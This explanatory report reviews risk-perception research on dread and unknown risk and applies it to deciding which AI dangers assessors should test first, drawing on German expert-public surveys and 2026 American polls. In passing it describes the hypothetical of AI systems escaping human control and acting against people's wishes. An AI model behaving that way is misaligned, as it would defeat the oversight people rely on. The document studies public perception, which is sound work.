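# Dread, unfamiliarity and public fear in deciding which AI dangers to assess first

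## What are dread risk and unknown risk, and how are they measured?

AI systems may help someone build a biological weapon, break into a power company's network or write convincing scam letters, and they may tell a sick person to stop taking a medicine. Companies, governments and independent researchers test AI systems for such dangers, but they don't have enough money, skilled staff or time to test for all of them, so somebody has to decide which to assess first. They could start with the dangers likely to do the most harm or with those the public fears most, and the two orders can differ. Psychologists have studied why for about fifty years. Their best-known answer is that people's sense of how risky something is depends on two broad qualities, dread risk and unknown risk, neither of which is the same as the number of people the hazard kills.

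A *risk domain* is a class of harm from AI that assessors treat as one item, such as biological weapons, cyberattack, fraud or unsafe health advice. Assessors choose where one domain stops and the next begins, and the choice matters because ten kinds of fraud listed separately would each look less pressing than fraud as a whole. *Assessment effort* is the money, staff, tests and rules used to find out how dangerous AI systems are in a domain. It does not include making those systems safer afterwards.

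*Expected harm* is the sum, over possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its harm. For outcomes numbered 1 to n, with probabilities p and harms h:

expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

*Worst-case severity* is the harm of the worst outcome that assessors think plausible, whatever its probability. Two domains can have the same expected harm but very different worst-case severity. Suppose that in one domain, bad advice from AI systems kills 100 people every year. In another, there is a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. Expected harm is 100 deaths a year in both, but worst-case severity is 10,000 times greater for the attack. A budget allocated by expected harm would be split equally between the domains, while one allocated by worst-case severity would go almost entirely to the attack.

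In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson calls it a myth that we should judge a risk by its expected harm, the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. But expected harm is still a useful reference point for describing how people judge risks, whether or not they ought to follow it.

### From accident records to questionnaires

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to determine how safe is safe enough from records of the risks that society already tolerated. As Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein explain in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, his "revealed preference" method assumes that society has already reached, by trial and error, a nearly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of each activity. If so, figures on deaths and economic benefits show which trade-offs people accept. Starr concluded from these figures that the acceptable risk of an activity grows roughly with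 the cube of its benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit may carry eight times the risk. He also concluded that, for the same benefit, people will accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, like skiing, than from hazards imposed on them, like food preservatives.

Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, questions the distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks. On Starr's scheme, sailing your own boat is voluntary and taking a car ferry is involuntary, although nobody forces the passengers aboard. Another difference, perhaps who is steering, might fit the figures better. The assumption of a near-optimal balance is even weaker, because people can hardly have accepted a trade-off over a risk they had not heard of, and a new technology has no long record to consult.

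Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues directly asked 76 people from the Oregon branch of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, to rate hazards, and published the answers in 1978. In this general approach, now called the *psychometric paradigm*, people rate many hazards on many scales and researchers look for patterns in the ratings.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with nearly the same wording. Participants judged 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Some judged how risky each one was and others how beneficial. Those judging risk considered the chance of dying for everyone affected, including, for electricity, the miners who dig the coal. They sorted the 30 items from least to most risky, gave the least risky a score of 10, and scored the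 rest in proportion, so a 20 meant twice as risky.

Everyone then said whether each hazard was too risky, acceptable, or safer than it needed to be, and by how much. The "risk adjustment factor" is 3 if someone said a hazard should be three times safer, 1 if they called it acceptable, and one half if they said it could be twice as risky. Dividing a hazard's perceived risk by this factor gives the level of risk people would accept. In the newer study, motor vehicles scored 50 for perceived risk, and the people who gave that score wanted them to be 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable level was about 6.3.

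Finally, participants rated the hazards on nine seven-point scales. The table lists the scales with the average ratings that Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants gave three of the hazards in 2013.

| What the scale asks | 1 means | 7 means | Nuclear power | Food colouring | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do people take on the risk voluntarily? | voluntary | involuntary | 5.1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
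| Does death or injury come at once? | immediate | delayed | 4.4 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| Do the people exposed know the risk? | known precisely | not known | 3.6 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Does science know the risk? | known precisely | not known | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Can skill or care avoid the harm? | uncontrollable | controllable | 2.2 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Is the risk new? | new | old | 3.7 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Does it kill one at a time or many at once? | one at a time | many at once | 6.0 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
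| Can people think about it calmly? | common | dreaded | 5.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Would a mishap be fatal? | certainly not | certainly | 5.7 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

Participants gave nuclear power extreme ratings on control and on the last three rows of the table. Food colouring frightened hardly any of them, but they thought its effects were slow to appear and its risks were poorly understood by the people who eat it. They did not dread bicycles or find their risks unfamiliar.

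### How nine scales become two factors

Ratings on many of the scales rise and fall together. When people rate a hazard as voluntary, they also tend to rate it as controllable and well known. A correlation measures how strongly two sets of ratings are related in this way. It is 1 when they move together perfectly, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one goes up exactly as the other goes down.

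Factor analysis reduces a large table of correlations to a few underlying dimensions. For example, if pupils who are good at algebra are also good at geometry and physics, and pupils who are good at French are also good at Spanish and German, then six columns of marks carry little more information than two would, one for mathematics and one for languages. The languages score is a weighted mixture of the marks, not the result of a separate exam, and it accounts for much of the difference between pupils. The calculation finds the mixture that accounts for as much of the variation as possible, then a second mixture, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much as possible of what remains.

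A scale's *loading* on a factor is its correlation with that factor. In the 2013 data, the dread scale has a loading of 0.90 on one factor, the catastrophe scale 0.85 and the control scale −0.88 (negative because a high rating on that scale means more control). The scale for whether exposed people know the risk has a loading of 0.98 on the other factor, and the scales for newness and scientific knowledge also load heavily on it. Squaring a factor's nine loadings and adding them up shows how much of the nine scales' variation it accounts for. The two factors account for 47% and 37%, or 84% together, and a third would add only 6%.

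Researchers name the factors by looking at which scales load heavily on each one and picking a word that seems to fit. The 1978 team called its factors "technological risk" and "severity", and the scales divided between them less cleanly than the later labels suggest. Ratings of dread loaded about equally on both factors, at 0.67 and 0.60, while lack of control and involuntariness grouped with newness and ignorance. By 2013, lack of control loaded clearly on the dread factor, and involuntariness was split between the two. The factors reflect real regularities in the ratings, but their makeup varies a little with the hazards, scales and participants in the study.

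*Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) contains the best-known map of the two factors, covering 81 hazards rated on 18 characteristics. *Dread risk* groups hazards that people see as dreaded, uncontrollable, fatal, involuntary and catastrophic, even globally so. Hazards also score high on it when people think the risk is growing, is hard to reduce, threatens future generations, or falls on people other than those who benefit. *Unknown risk* groups hazards that are new, have delayed effects, cause harm that people cannot observe, and are poorly understood both by science and by those exposed.

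Hazards fall into every combination of the two factors. Radioactive waste and DNA technology were high on both, while power mowers and bicycles were low on both. Nerve gas and large dams were dreaded but familiar, and microwave ovens and water chlorination were unfamiliar but not dreaded. Several studies also found a third factor, the number of people exposed. Slovic and his co-authors reported that splitting a hazard into parts, such as dividing nuclear power into waste transport, uranium mining and reactor accidents, made little difference to the pattern. This suggests that the result doesn't depend much on how finely hazards are divided.

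The results depend on the questions, because the researcher chooses the scales and people who compare hazards freely can use quite different ones. Slovic and colleagues describe work by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky in which people judged homicide to be similar to war and terrorism, although its ratings on the standard scales were very different from theirs. In another study, which used open-ended questions, nobody mentioned future generations, whereas people asked to rate the threat to future generations had seemed concerned about it. People may therefore give a concern a high rating when asked about it, even if they would not have thought of it themselves.

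Dread predicts lay people's attitudes to a hazard better than unknown risk does. In the American data of the time, the higher a hazard scored on the dread factor, the riskier lay people judged it, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the stricter the regulation they wanted.

### Why experts gave a different order

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein also asked students, members of the Active Club (a business and professional club) and professional risk assessors to judge how risky the 30 hazards were. The table gives some of the resulting ranks, where 1 is the most risky.

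| Hazard | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |
| Electric power (non-nuclear) | 18 | 19 | 19 | 9 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The best-known disagreement is over nuclear power, which the League ranked first and the experts ranked twentieth. But lay people and experts agreed about cars and smoking, and the lay groups differed among themselves. The businesspeople, for example, ranked nuclear power eighth.

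In their 1979 article *Rating the Risks*, the three researchers asked whether people who judge risk are simply estimating deaths. They found technical estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the 30 hazards. The experts' average ratings followed these estimates so closely that the researchers concluded the experts treated risk and annual deaths as the same thing. Lay people's ratings followed the estimates only moderately. The experts' ratings had no relation to any of the nine characteristics. But the researchers could predict the ratings of the League and the students almost perfectly from dread, the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal, and the raters' own estimates of deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one.

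Slovic and his co-authors report that lay people asked to estimate annual deaths give figures somewhat like the technical ones. When the question is about "risk", their answers also reflect other concerns, including the threat to future generations and *catastrophic potential*, the capacity of a hazard to kill many people in one event. On this reading, much of the disagreement between experts and the public comes from using "risk" in different senses, rather than from public ignorance of what kills people. Whether the public's wider sense deserves weight in setting priorities is a separate question.

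The researchers thought that the potential for disaster explained much or all of the gap between nuclear power's perceived risk and its yearly deaths. They asked people to estimate deaths in an average year and then say how many times worse a disastrous year would be. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, the main official study of the period, put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in a given year. The lay ratings of nuclear power's risk look much closer to worst-case severity than to expected harm. Respondents' worst-case estimates were also far above the official one, so their ratings reflected both a different notion of risk and different beliefs about the facts.

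For most of the other hazards disaster played only a small part, so it cannot explain lay ratings in general.

The expert half of the comparison is weaker than its fame suggests. Sjöberg objects that the group was very small and that its members were general risk assessors who claimed, implausibly in his view, to know about everything from food colouring to aviation. His own studies used specialists in a single field. Their risk judgements had much the same structure as the public's, but their ratings were lower only for the risks they were responsible for. Nuclear engineers thought nuclear power far safer than the public did but rated radon, a natural radioactive gas, just as the public did. Food specialists agreed with the public about some food risks that were not their responsibility. This pattern does not fit well with the idea that experts judge risk dispassionately by counting deaths.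 Specialists could give lower ratings because they know their own field better or because they are used to defending it, and it is impossible to tell which from the ratings alone.

### What later studies confirmed

Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 Americans online in August 2013 and kept the 75 who passed attention checks. Participants received $3 for a task that took about 90 minutes. They were a more varied group than the League members but still a small one, with 33 judging risk and 42 judging benefit.

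The order of the hazards had barely changed in 35 years. The rank correlation between the old and new orderings was 0.83 for risks and 0.91 for benefits. Two factors again summarised the nine scales, but individual hazards had moved. Nuclear power, an outlier on unknown risk in 1978, was now tenth of the 30 on that factor, though still high on dread. Vaccination had risen on both factors. Its risks seemed fairly well known to science (2.7 on the seven-point scale) but much less so to the people exposed (4.3), a wider gap than for most items on the list. A hazard's position on the unknown factor can evidently change within a generation, so a technology that scores high because it is new may not stay there.

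In 2013, hazards high on dread seemed riskier. Contrary to the popular version of the theory, hazards high on unknown risk seemed less risky, and the effect was about as large. Handguns, smoking and fire fighting, for example, were rated as very dangerous even though the ways they kill are well known. When the researchers put all nine scales into one equation, the newness scale was associated with higher perceived risk, but such estimates are fragile with 30 hazards and nine overlapping scales. The safest reading is that dread is reliably linked to perceived risk and unfamiliarity is not.

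The most important finding for setting priorities did not replicate. In 1978, the riskier people thought a hazard was, the more they wanted its risk reduced. The correlation was 0.75 among participants who had judged benefits and 0.66 among those who had judged risks. In 2013 the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, and neither differed reliably from zero. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, 77, but an adjustment factor of about 1, meaning that people on average considered the current level of risk acceptable.

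Several explanations are possible. The League may have held stricter standards than the public. Many of the hazards have also become safer, and the share of judgements calling for more safety fell from 50% to about 26%. Noise probably contributed too, since it pulls correlations towards zero. Participants agreed with one another about the adjustments far less than the League members had (0.28 and 0.21, against 0.50, on a scale where 1 is full agreement), and some averages look odd. For example, the people who judged risk wanted skiing to be twelve times safer, though they had rated it less risky than the average item. Even so, a high risk rating doesn't show that people want action, so a survey about priorities has to ask about them directly.

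Sjöberg adds another reason to keep them apart. When a questionnaire does not specify whose risk it means, people seem to rate the risk to others, which they usually put higher than the risk to themselves. His surveys suggest that demand for public action on smoking and similar habits follows the perceived risk to others, while demand for action on technologies depends more on the risk people see to themselves. This ambiguity can't explain the change since 1978, because the wording stayed almost the same, but it may matter for digital technology. In a 1999 Swedish survey, people saw the risks of information technology as mainly a problem for others, apparently because they believed they could protect themselves.

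*The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey, 2025) reports a larger and more recent test, in which 382 people rated 24 items. Nine of the items were new to the list and reflected current worries such as global warming and fake news on the internet. The ratings averaged across people again produced dread risk and unknown risk, so the two factors can also describe hazards that the 1978 study did not cover. However, individuals' ratings gave the two factors only modest support. They also showed a very strong inverse relation between risk and benefit, meaning that people rated items as safer when they thought them more beneficial. The 1978 and 2013 studies had compared average risk with average benefit and found no real relation.

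The psychologist Gilad Feldman's group is replicating the 1978 study as a registered report, in which reviewers examine the plan before data collection. The plan has 18 items, including some about COVID-19, and its main hypothesis is that perceived risk and benefit are negatively correlated. Fox-Glassman, one of the reviewers, welcomed the larger sample but warned that either outcome would be hard to interpret, because the world has changed over four decades and people judge a hazard partly by comparison with the others on the list. To keep the task short, each participant rates the hazards on only two of the nine characteristics, which makes the study a poor test of the dread and unknown factors, though it is still a good test of the link between risk and benefit.

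### What averaging does to the numbers

The main technical dispute in this field has been over the gap between averaged and individual results. An invented example shows how this gap arises. Four people rate three hazards for dread and risk, and each cell gives the dread rating followed by the risk rating.

| | Bicycles | Surgery | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4, 4 | 5, 5 | 6, 6 |
| Ben | 4, 2 | 5, 3 | 6, 4 |
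| Carol | 2, 4 | 3, 5 | 4, 6 |
| Dan | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Average** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |

In the bottom row, the average ratings for dread and risk match exactly, so the correlation is 1 and dread seems to explain 100% of the differences in perceived risk. Across the twelve individual pairs of ratings, the correlation is only 0.4. Squaring it gives the share of the variation that dread explains, which is 16%. Ben gives high numbers for dread and low ones for risk, Carol does the opposite, and averaging cancels out these differences along with any careless slips. The averages keep what the group has in common, so they show a much more consistent pattern than the individual ratings do.

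Real data show this pattern. Slovic and colleagues reanalyzed the ratings of 95 lay people, first correlating the average ratings across 30 hazards, then testing for each hazard whether the individuals who dreaded it more also thought it riskier. The correlation between dread and perceived risk was 0.68 across hazards but 0.19 across individuals. For the severity of a mishap it fell from 0.71 to 0.26, and for the wish to see the risk reduced, from 0.81 to 0.43. The researchers called this "modest support" for applying the theory to individuals. They also gave three reasons to expect low correlations: individual ratings contain mistakes, people use the scales differently, and when everyone agrees that something is dreadful, there are no differences left to correlate.

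Lennart Sjöberg, a psychologist at the Stockholm School of Economics, drew a much harsher conclusion. In *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches*, published in 1996, he called the model's explanatory power a "statistical illusion" produced by working with means. He later argued that the model explains about 20% of the variation in perceived risk among individuals, whereas the averages had suggested 60% or more. Applying the larger figure to individuals commits the ecological fallacy, which means inferring something about individuals from a pattern that holds between groups or averages. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, he argued that repeating a result with the same misleading method does not make it more valid. The 2013 replication is open to this criticism because it deliberately copied the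 original method. Fox-Glassman and Weber themselves acknowledge that averaged data probably make people look more consistent than they are.

The best reply to the critics is that most researchers who stopped averaging also changed the question, from why nuclear power gets higher ratings than bicycles to why Ann rates nuclear power higher than Ben does. In the invented table, dread and risk correlate perfectly across the three hazards for each person, but the correlation across the four people for nuclear power is zero. *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm* (Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2007) separated the effects of the two changes using a survey in Santiago, Chile. Averaging did inflate the model's explanatory power, as Sjöberg said, but switching from differences between hazards to differences between people lowered it by a similar amount.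 So part of the low explanatory power that critics found came from using the model to explain differences between people, which it was not built to do.

Other work with individual ratings also weakens the theory without refuting it. In *Exploring the "Psychometric Paradigm"*, Marris, Langford and colleagues (1997) surveyed 131 residents of Norwich, England. Some of the strong correlations between characteristics disappeared when they looked at individuals, which weakens the evidence for the factors, but the links between the characteristics and perceived risk held for most respondents. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) gives the theory more support, reporting that factors of the usual kind explain individual participants' judgements better than researchers had supposed.

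Whether to analyze average or individual ratings depends on what the ratings are for. Averages are reasonable for ranking risk domains, because the ranking compares how a population sees each domain. They do not show that any given citizen's worry about a technology comes mostly from dread, and they can hide disagreement within the public. For example, an overall average would not show that businesspeople ranked nuclear power eighth.

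Sjöberg made two other objections, which apply whichever level is chosen. First, the standard scales leave out an important quality, the sense that a technology tampers with nature, which in some data sets accounts for what dread would otherwise explain. Second, Sjöberg thinks people probably dread hazards because they already believe them to be risky, whereas the usual account is that dread makes hazards seem risky. A correlation between dread and perceived risk fits both accounts, but they have very different implications for a ranking. If dread shapes people's estimates of danger, it might distort them, whereas if it results from those estimates, correcting for it would mean correcting twice.

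Slovic and his co-authors had already described a study that could help. A researcher would invent hazards, varying their catastrophic potential, familiarity and other qualities independently, and ask each person to judge all of them. Each person's answers would then show how much weight that person gave to each quality. Slovic's team worried that some combinations of qualities would match nothing in the real world and be hard to judge.

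## Which AI dangers do people fear, and do they want those dealt with first?

In a September 2026 poll, nearly three-quarters of Americans said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Pollsters hardly ever ask people to choose between AI dangers, but the few relevant results mostly suggest that people would not put catastrophe first. The study closest to the psychometric tradition, from Germany, also found that people rated some everyday dangers as riskier than extinction.

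### How the German public and AI researchers rated 71 scenarios

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts. Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 one-line scenarios of what AI might do within ten years, such as creating many jobs or considering humans a threat. A survey company recruited the public sample to resemble the German population in age, gender, region and social position. The researchers found the experts through their own contacts and through lists of authors and conference speakers. Most of the experts lived in Germany, and 11 of the 119 reported only basic knowledge of AI.

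Participants answered five questions about each scenario on six-point scales: how likely it was within ten years, how risky for them personally, how harmful for society, how useful, and how good or bad it would be if it came true. The researchers dropped the question about society because the answers correlated with those about personal risk. They converted the rest to a scale from −100 to 100. On average, the public put risk at 35 and benefit at −5, while the experts put risk at 19 and benefit at 15. The public's overall verdict was negative (−20), and the experts' was close to neutral (−4).

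The team then predicted each person's overall verdict from their average ratings of risk and benefit. Benefit counted about twice as much as risk among the public (weights of 0.70 and 0.36) and about three times as much among the experts (0.62 and 0.20). The two groups weighted benefit similarly, but the experts gave risk much less weight.

That comparison is between people, but ranking dangers requires a comparison between scenarios, where the gap nearly disappears. When the researchers averaged the answers to each scenario and repeated the calculation, the weight on risk was 0.50 for the public and 0.48 for the experts, so risk puts both groups off a scenario about equally. They disagree more about how risky and how likely each scenario is.

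The table shows five scenarios that the public thought much more likely than the experts did, followed by three more everyday worries.

| Within ten years, AI … | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Personal risk, experts | Personal risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −22 | 26 | 18 | 40 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
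| has its own consciousness | −52 | −11 | 27 | 51 |
| considers humans as a threat | −47 | −12 | 23 | 39 |
| supervises our private life | 61 | 56 | 65 | 67 |
| knows everything about me | 35 | 44 | 74 | 61 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 | 46 | 49 |

Compared with the public, the experts thought AI was more likely to improve people's health. But they were more pessimistic about bias, and thought AI was more likely to favour certain groups of people.

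But the experts' averages for single scenarios are imprecise. Each expert gave only 15 ratings, and there were 71 scenarios, so each scenario got about 25 expert ratings, compared with more than 230 from the public. Averages of 25 ratings would vary more than averages of 230 even if the two groups thought exactly alike, yet Brauner and colleagues take the wider spread of the experts' averages as a sign of more nuanced judgement.

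The oddest result, in the last column, is that the public saw more personal risk in AI supervising private life (67) than in AI destroying humanity (42), which nobody would survive. People may have taken probability into account, since they thought surveillance likely and extinction unlikely. If so, their ratings were closer to expected harm than to worst-case severity, unlike the ratings of nuclear power in the 1970s. Or they may have answered quickly. When asked how good or bad the destruction of humanity would be, they gave an average score of −43, although a score near −100 would seem more fitting. The researchers accept that one-line scenarios capture quick emotional reactions more than considered judgements.

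*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the public sample, reports that perceived risk and benefit together account for 96.4% of the variation in how good or bad people thought each of the 71 scenarios was. Expected likelihood had no significant relation to these ratings. The question told people to assume that the scenario had come true, so its likelihood ought not to have mattered, and the result does not show that people ignore probability.

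### Where AI hazards would fall on the dread and unknown scales

The German team measured overall risk and benefit but did not ask how much people dread each scenario, or how new and poorly understood it seems. Brauner (2024) draws a similar contrast in *Mapping acceptance*, describing Slovic's work as more concerned with how people perceive and categorise risks.

No published study seems to have rated separate AI hazards on the dread and unknown scales. The closest is the Basel Risk Norms, a data set for which Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk on nine scales almost identical to those of 1978. "Artificial intelligence" is a single entry on the list, so its ratings don't distinguish between hazards as different as scam calls and runaway machines. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher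 Education* (2026) does separate 12 AI risk domains, including job losses, misinformation and security weaknesses, but its participants rated only how concerned they were about each, from 1 to 5.

For now, anyone who places particular AI hazards on the two factors is guessing, although the wording of the scales narrows the guesses. Every entry in the next table is inferred from that wording, not taken from a survey. "Loss of control" means that AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them.

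| What the scale asks | AI-assisted biological attack | Loss of control | AI-assisted fraud | Biased decisions by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary? | no | no | no, though victims take part | no |
| Immediate or delayed harm? | delayed by days or weeks | unclear | soon | often delayed |
| Known to the people exposed? | poorly | poorly | fairly well | poorly, since victims rarely see it |
| Known to science? | diseases well, AI's contribution less so | poorly | well | fairly well, from records of decisions |
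| Can skill or care avoid it? | hardly | hardly | partly | hardly |
| New or old? | old threat, new route | new | old crime, new tools | old wrong, new form |
| One at a time or many at once? | many | many | one | one, repeated many times |
| Calm or dread? | dread | dread | mostly calm | mostly calm |
| Fatal? | often | possibly for everyone | rarely | rarely |

Biological attack and fraud are the easier cases. An attack with a pathogen resembles nerve gas, which Slovic's participants dreaded, so people very likely dread it too. Its place on the unknown factor is less certain, because nerve gas was familiar to the participants and DNA technology was not. Fraud is one of the most familiar crimes. Phone calls with cloned voices may make it feel new for a few years, but a hazard's position on the unknown factor can change over time, as nuclear power's did.

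Loss of control should score high on both dread and unfamiliarity. A survey in Germany offers a little evidence for this. The public rated the personal risk of AI that humans can no longer control at 57, well above the average of 35 for all scenarios. But the survey asked about risk, and people can think something is risky without dreading it.

Biased decisions are the hardest danger to place on the dread and unknown factors. Suppose a bank's system unfairly turns down a loan application. The applicant did not choose the risk, could not have avoided it by being careful, and is harmed by a system that benefits the bank. Those qualities all tend to go with dread, yet the harm is seldom fatal and hardly anyone dreads a loan algorithm. The harm is also nearly invisible to the applicant, who may never learn why the bank refused, and invisibility is part of the unknown factor. A hazard like this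 could do a great deal of damage and cause very little fear.

Two factors may not be enough. Some studies found a third, the number of people exposed, and fraud and biased decisions would probably rank near the top on it. But in the Basel data, which covered 1,004 risks instead of 30, one component dominated, and the second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. Ratings of how new and how well known a risk is correlated at least as strongly with the dread component as with the other. Hussain and colleagues suggest that the split between dread and unknown risk may be too simple for a list that long. So if people both dread loss of control and find it unfamiliar, these may be parts of the same reaction, and a ranking that adjusted for each separately could correct for that reaction twice.

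### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

Ratings of this kind exist for Germany from 2024 or earlier. For 2026 there are opinion polls, almost all American, whose questions about AI are much broader.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 38% of American adults were very concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, and 35% were somewhat concerned. Together they make up the 73% reported in headlines. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Because the question said "could potentially", someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred and someone who puts it at one in two could both reasonably answer "very concerned".

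In the same poll, 52% of people were more concerned about AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity", and 33% were more concerned about harm by autonomous AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks without a person directing each step. A larger majority, 86%, supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Dread could explain this support, but so could distrust, because 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and people who distrust a company want someone else to check its work whatever the danger is.

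Twelve days earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) had reported that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and they were concerned about jobs, though optimistic about scientific advances.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so of protecting the country's workers. Roughly half said the same of promoting innovation,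 and slightly fewer of competing with China.

Chapman University in California runs a yearly survey of fears of every kind, from crime to illness, so fear of AI can be compared with fear of unrelated dangers. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (20 October 2026), people were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of cyberterrorism, climate change or running short of money. If dread alone set the order, cyberterrorism should have ranked higher, because it has much more catastrophic potential than a bad job market.

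Quinnipiac has repeatedly asked whether AI will do more good or harm in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% said more harm, up 11 points since April 2025 according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53%. The rise came before that autumn's news about warnings of rogue AI agents, and those warnings did not add to it. People may have been thinking about extinction in September, but that doesn't seem to have changed what they expected from AI in ordinary life.

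Views on the pace of AI also seem steady, as far as different pollsters' results can be compared. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share who say so at 63% in February. YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May, and the September survey for the Associated Press found 64%. The wording of the answers matters more than these small differences. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. Excluding them would raise Pew's figure to 75%, well above the September figure, so a careless comparison could find either a plateau or a fall in the same data.

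Other measures did get worse during 2026. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had cooled after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. Opinion also shifted differently by party. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, Democrats' confidence that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while Republicans' rose from 45% to 56%. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The hazard was the same for both parties, so qualities such as newness or catastrophic potential can't by themselves explain why their confidence moved in opposite directions.

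National averages hide other differences too. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) analyzed 5,255 Americans' answers to nine questions about AI risk from a Pew survey. Using latent class analysis, which groups people by their pattern of answers, they found four groups, which they called "Concerned Pragmatists" (43%), "Extreme Alarm" (29%), "Moderate Skeptics" (18%) and the "AI Ambivalent" (11%).

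Groups that worried more about AI also rated local driving hazards, such as speeding and drunk driving, as worse. The researchers see this as some support for the cultural theory of risk, which holds that people's worldviews shape what they fear across many hazards. It could also be that some people worry about most things or just tick the stronger answer. In either case, a high score for worry about AI partly reflects the person giving it. That is a good reason to ask people to compare dangers with one another, because a habit of ticking strong answers wouldn't affect how they rank them.

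### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, and published the results in April 2025. According to the university's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present threats such as discrimination and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI.

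In the experiments, the headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe. This did not displace their worries about present problems, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, which still worried them much more.

The order fitted other evidence from the time. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2023 American survey by Jamie Elsey and David Moss in which extinction was not a main concern for most people, who worried more about concrete matters like losing their jobs. It is less certain that the order lasted through 2026. By then the leaders of some AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and in the September survey for the Associated Press, human control and protecting workers ranked about equally.

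That comparison differs slightly from the Zurich team's. Keeping AI under human control can mean preventing a takeover or having a person read your benefits claim, and the loss of jobs is partly a prediction. The gap between present and future worries has probably narrowed, but researchers would have to repeat the Zurich questions to find out whether it has closed.

The finding about displacement looks more reliable. If fear of extinction drove out other worries, those worries should have faded by 2026, but they did not. In March, a Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and in September about 8 in 10 still wanted workers protected. The polls can't rule out that these figures would have been higher without the warnings. People in the experiment also read only a few headlines, which is far less exposure than months of news.

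This is only partly reassuring for anyone who sets priorities. People can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but a testing team that spends a month on biological weapons cannot spend that month on fraud. Warnings of catastrophe could therefore draw funding away from present harms even if the public stays just as concerned about them.

### Being worried, ranking a danger first and paying to reduce it

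Most of these polls measure worry, but headline writers treat the results as a list of priorities. People may worry about a danger without putting it ahead of others, and may put it ahead of others without being willing to give something up to reduce it. In the 2013 replication, for example, participants rated handguns riskiest but still acceptable.

The question about safety standards may be a weak measure of the third, even though it mentions slower development. Most Americans already think AI is developing too fast and would welcome a slowdown, so the 86% may include many people who would give up nothing they value.

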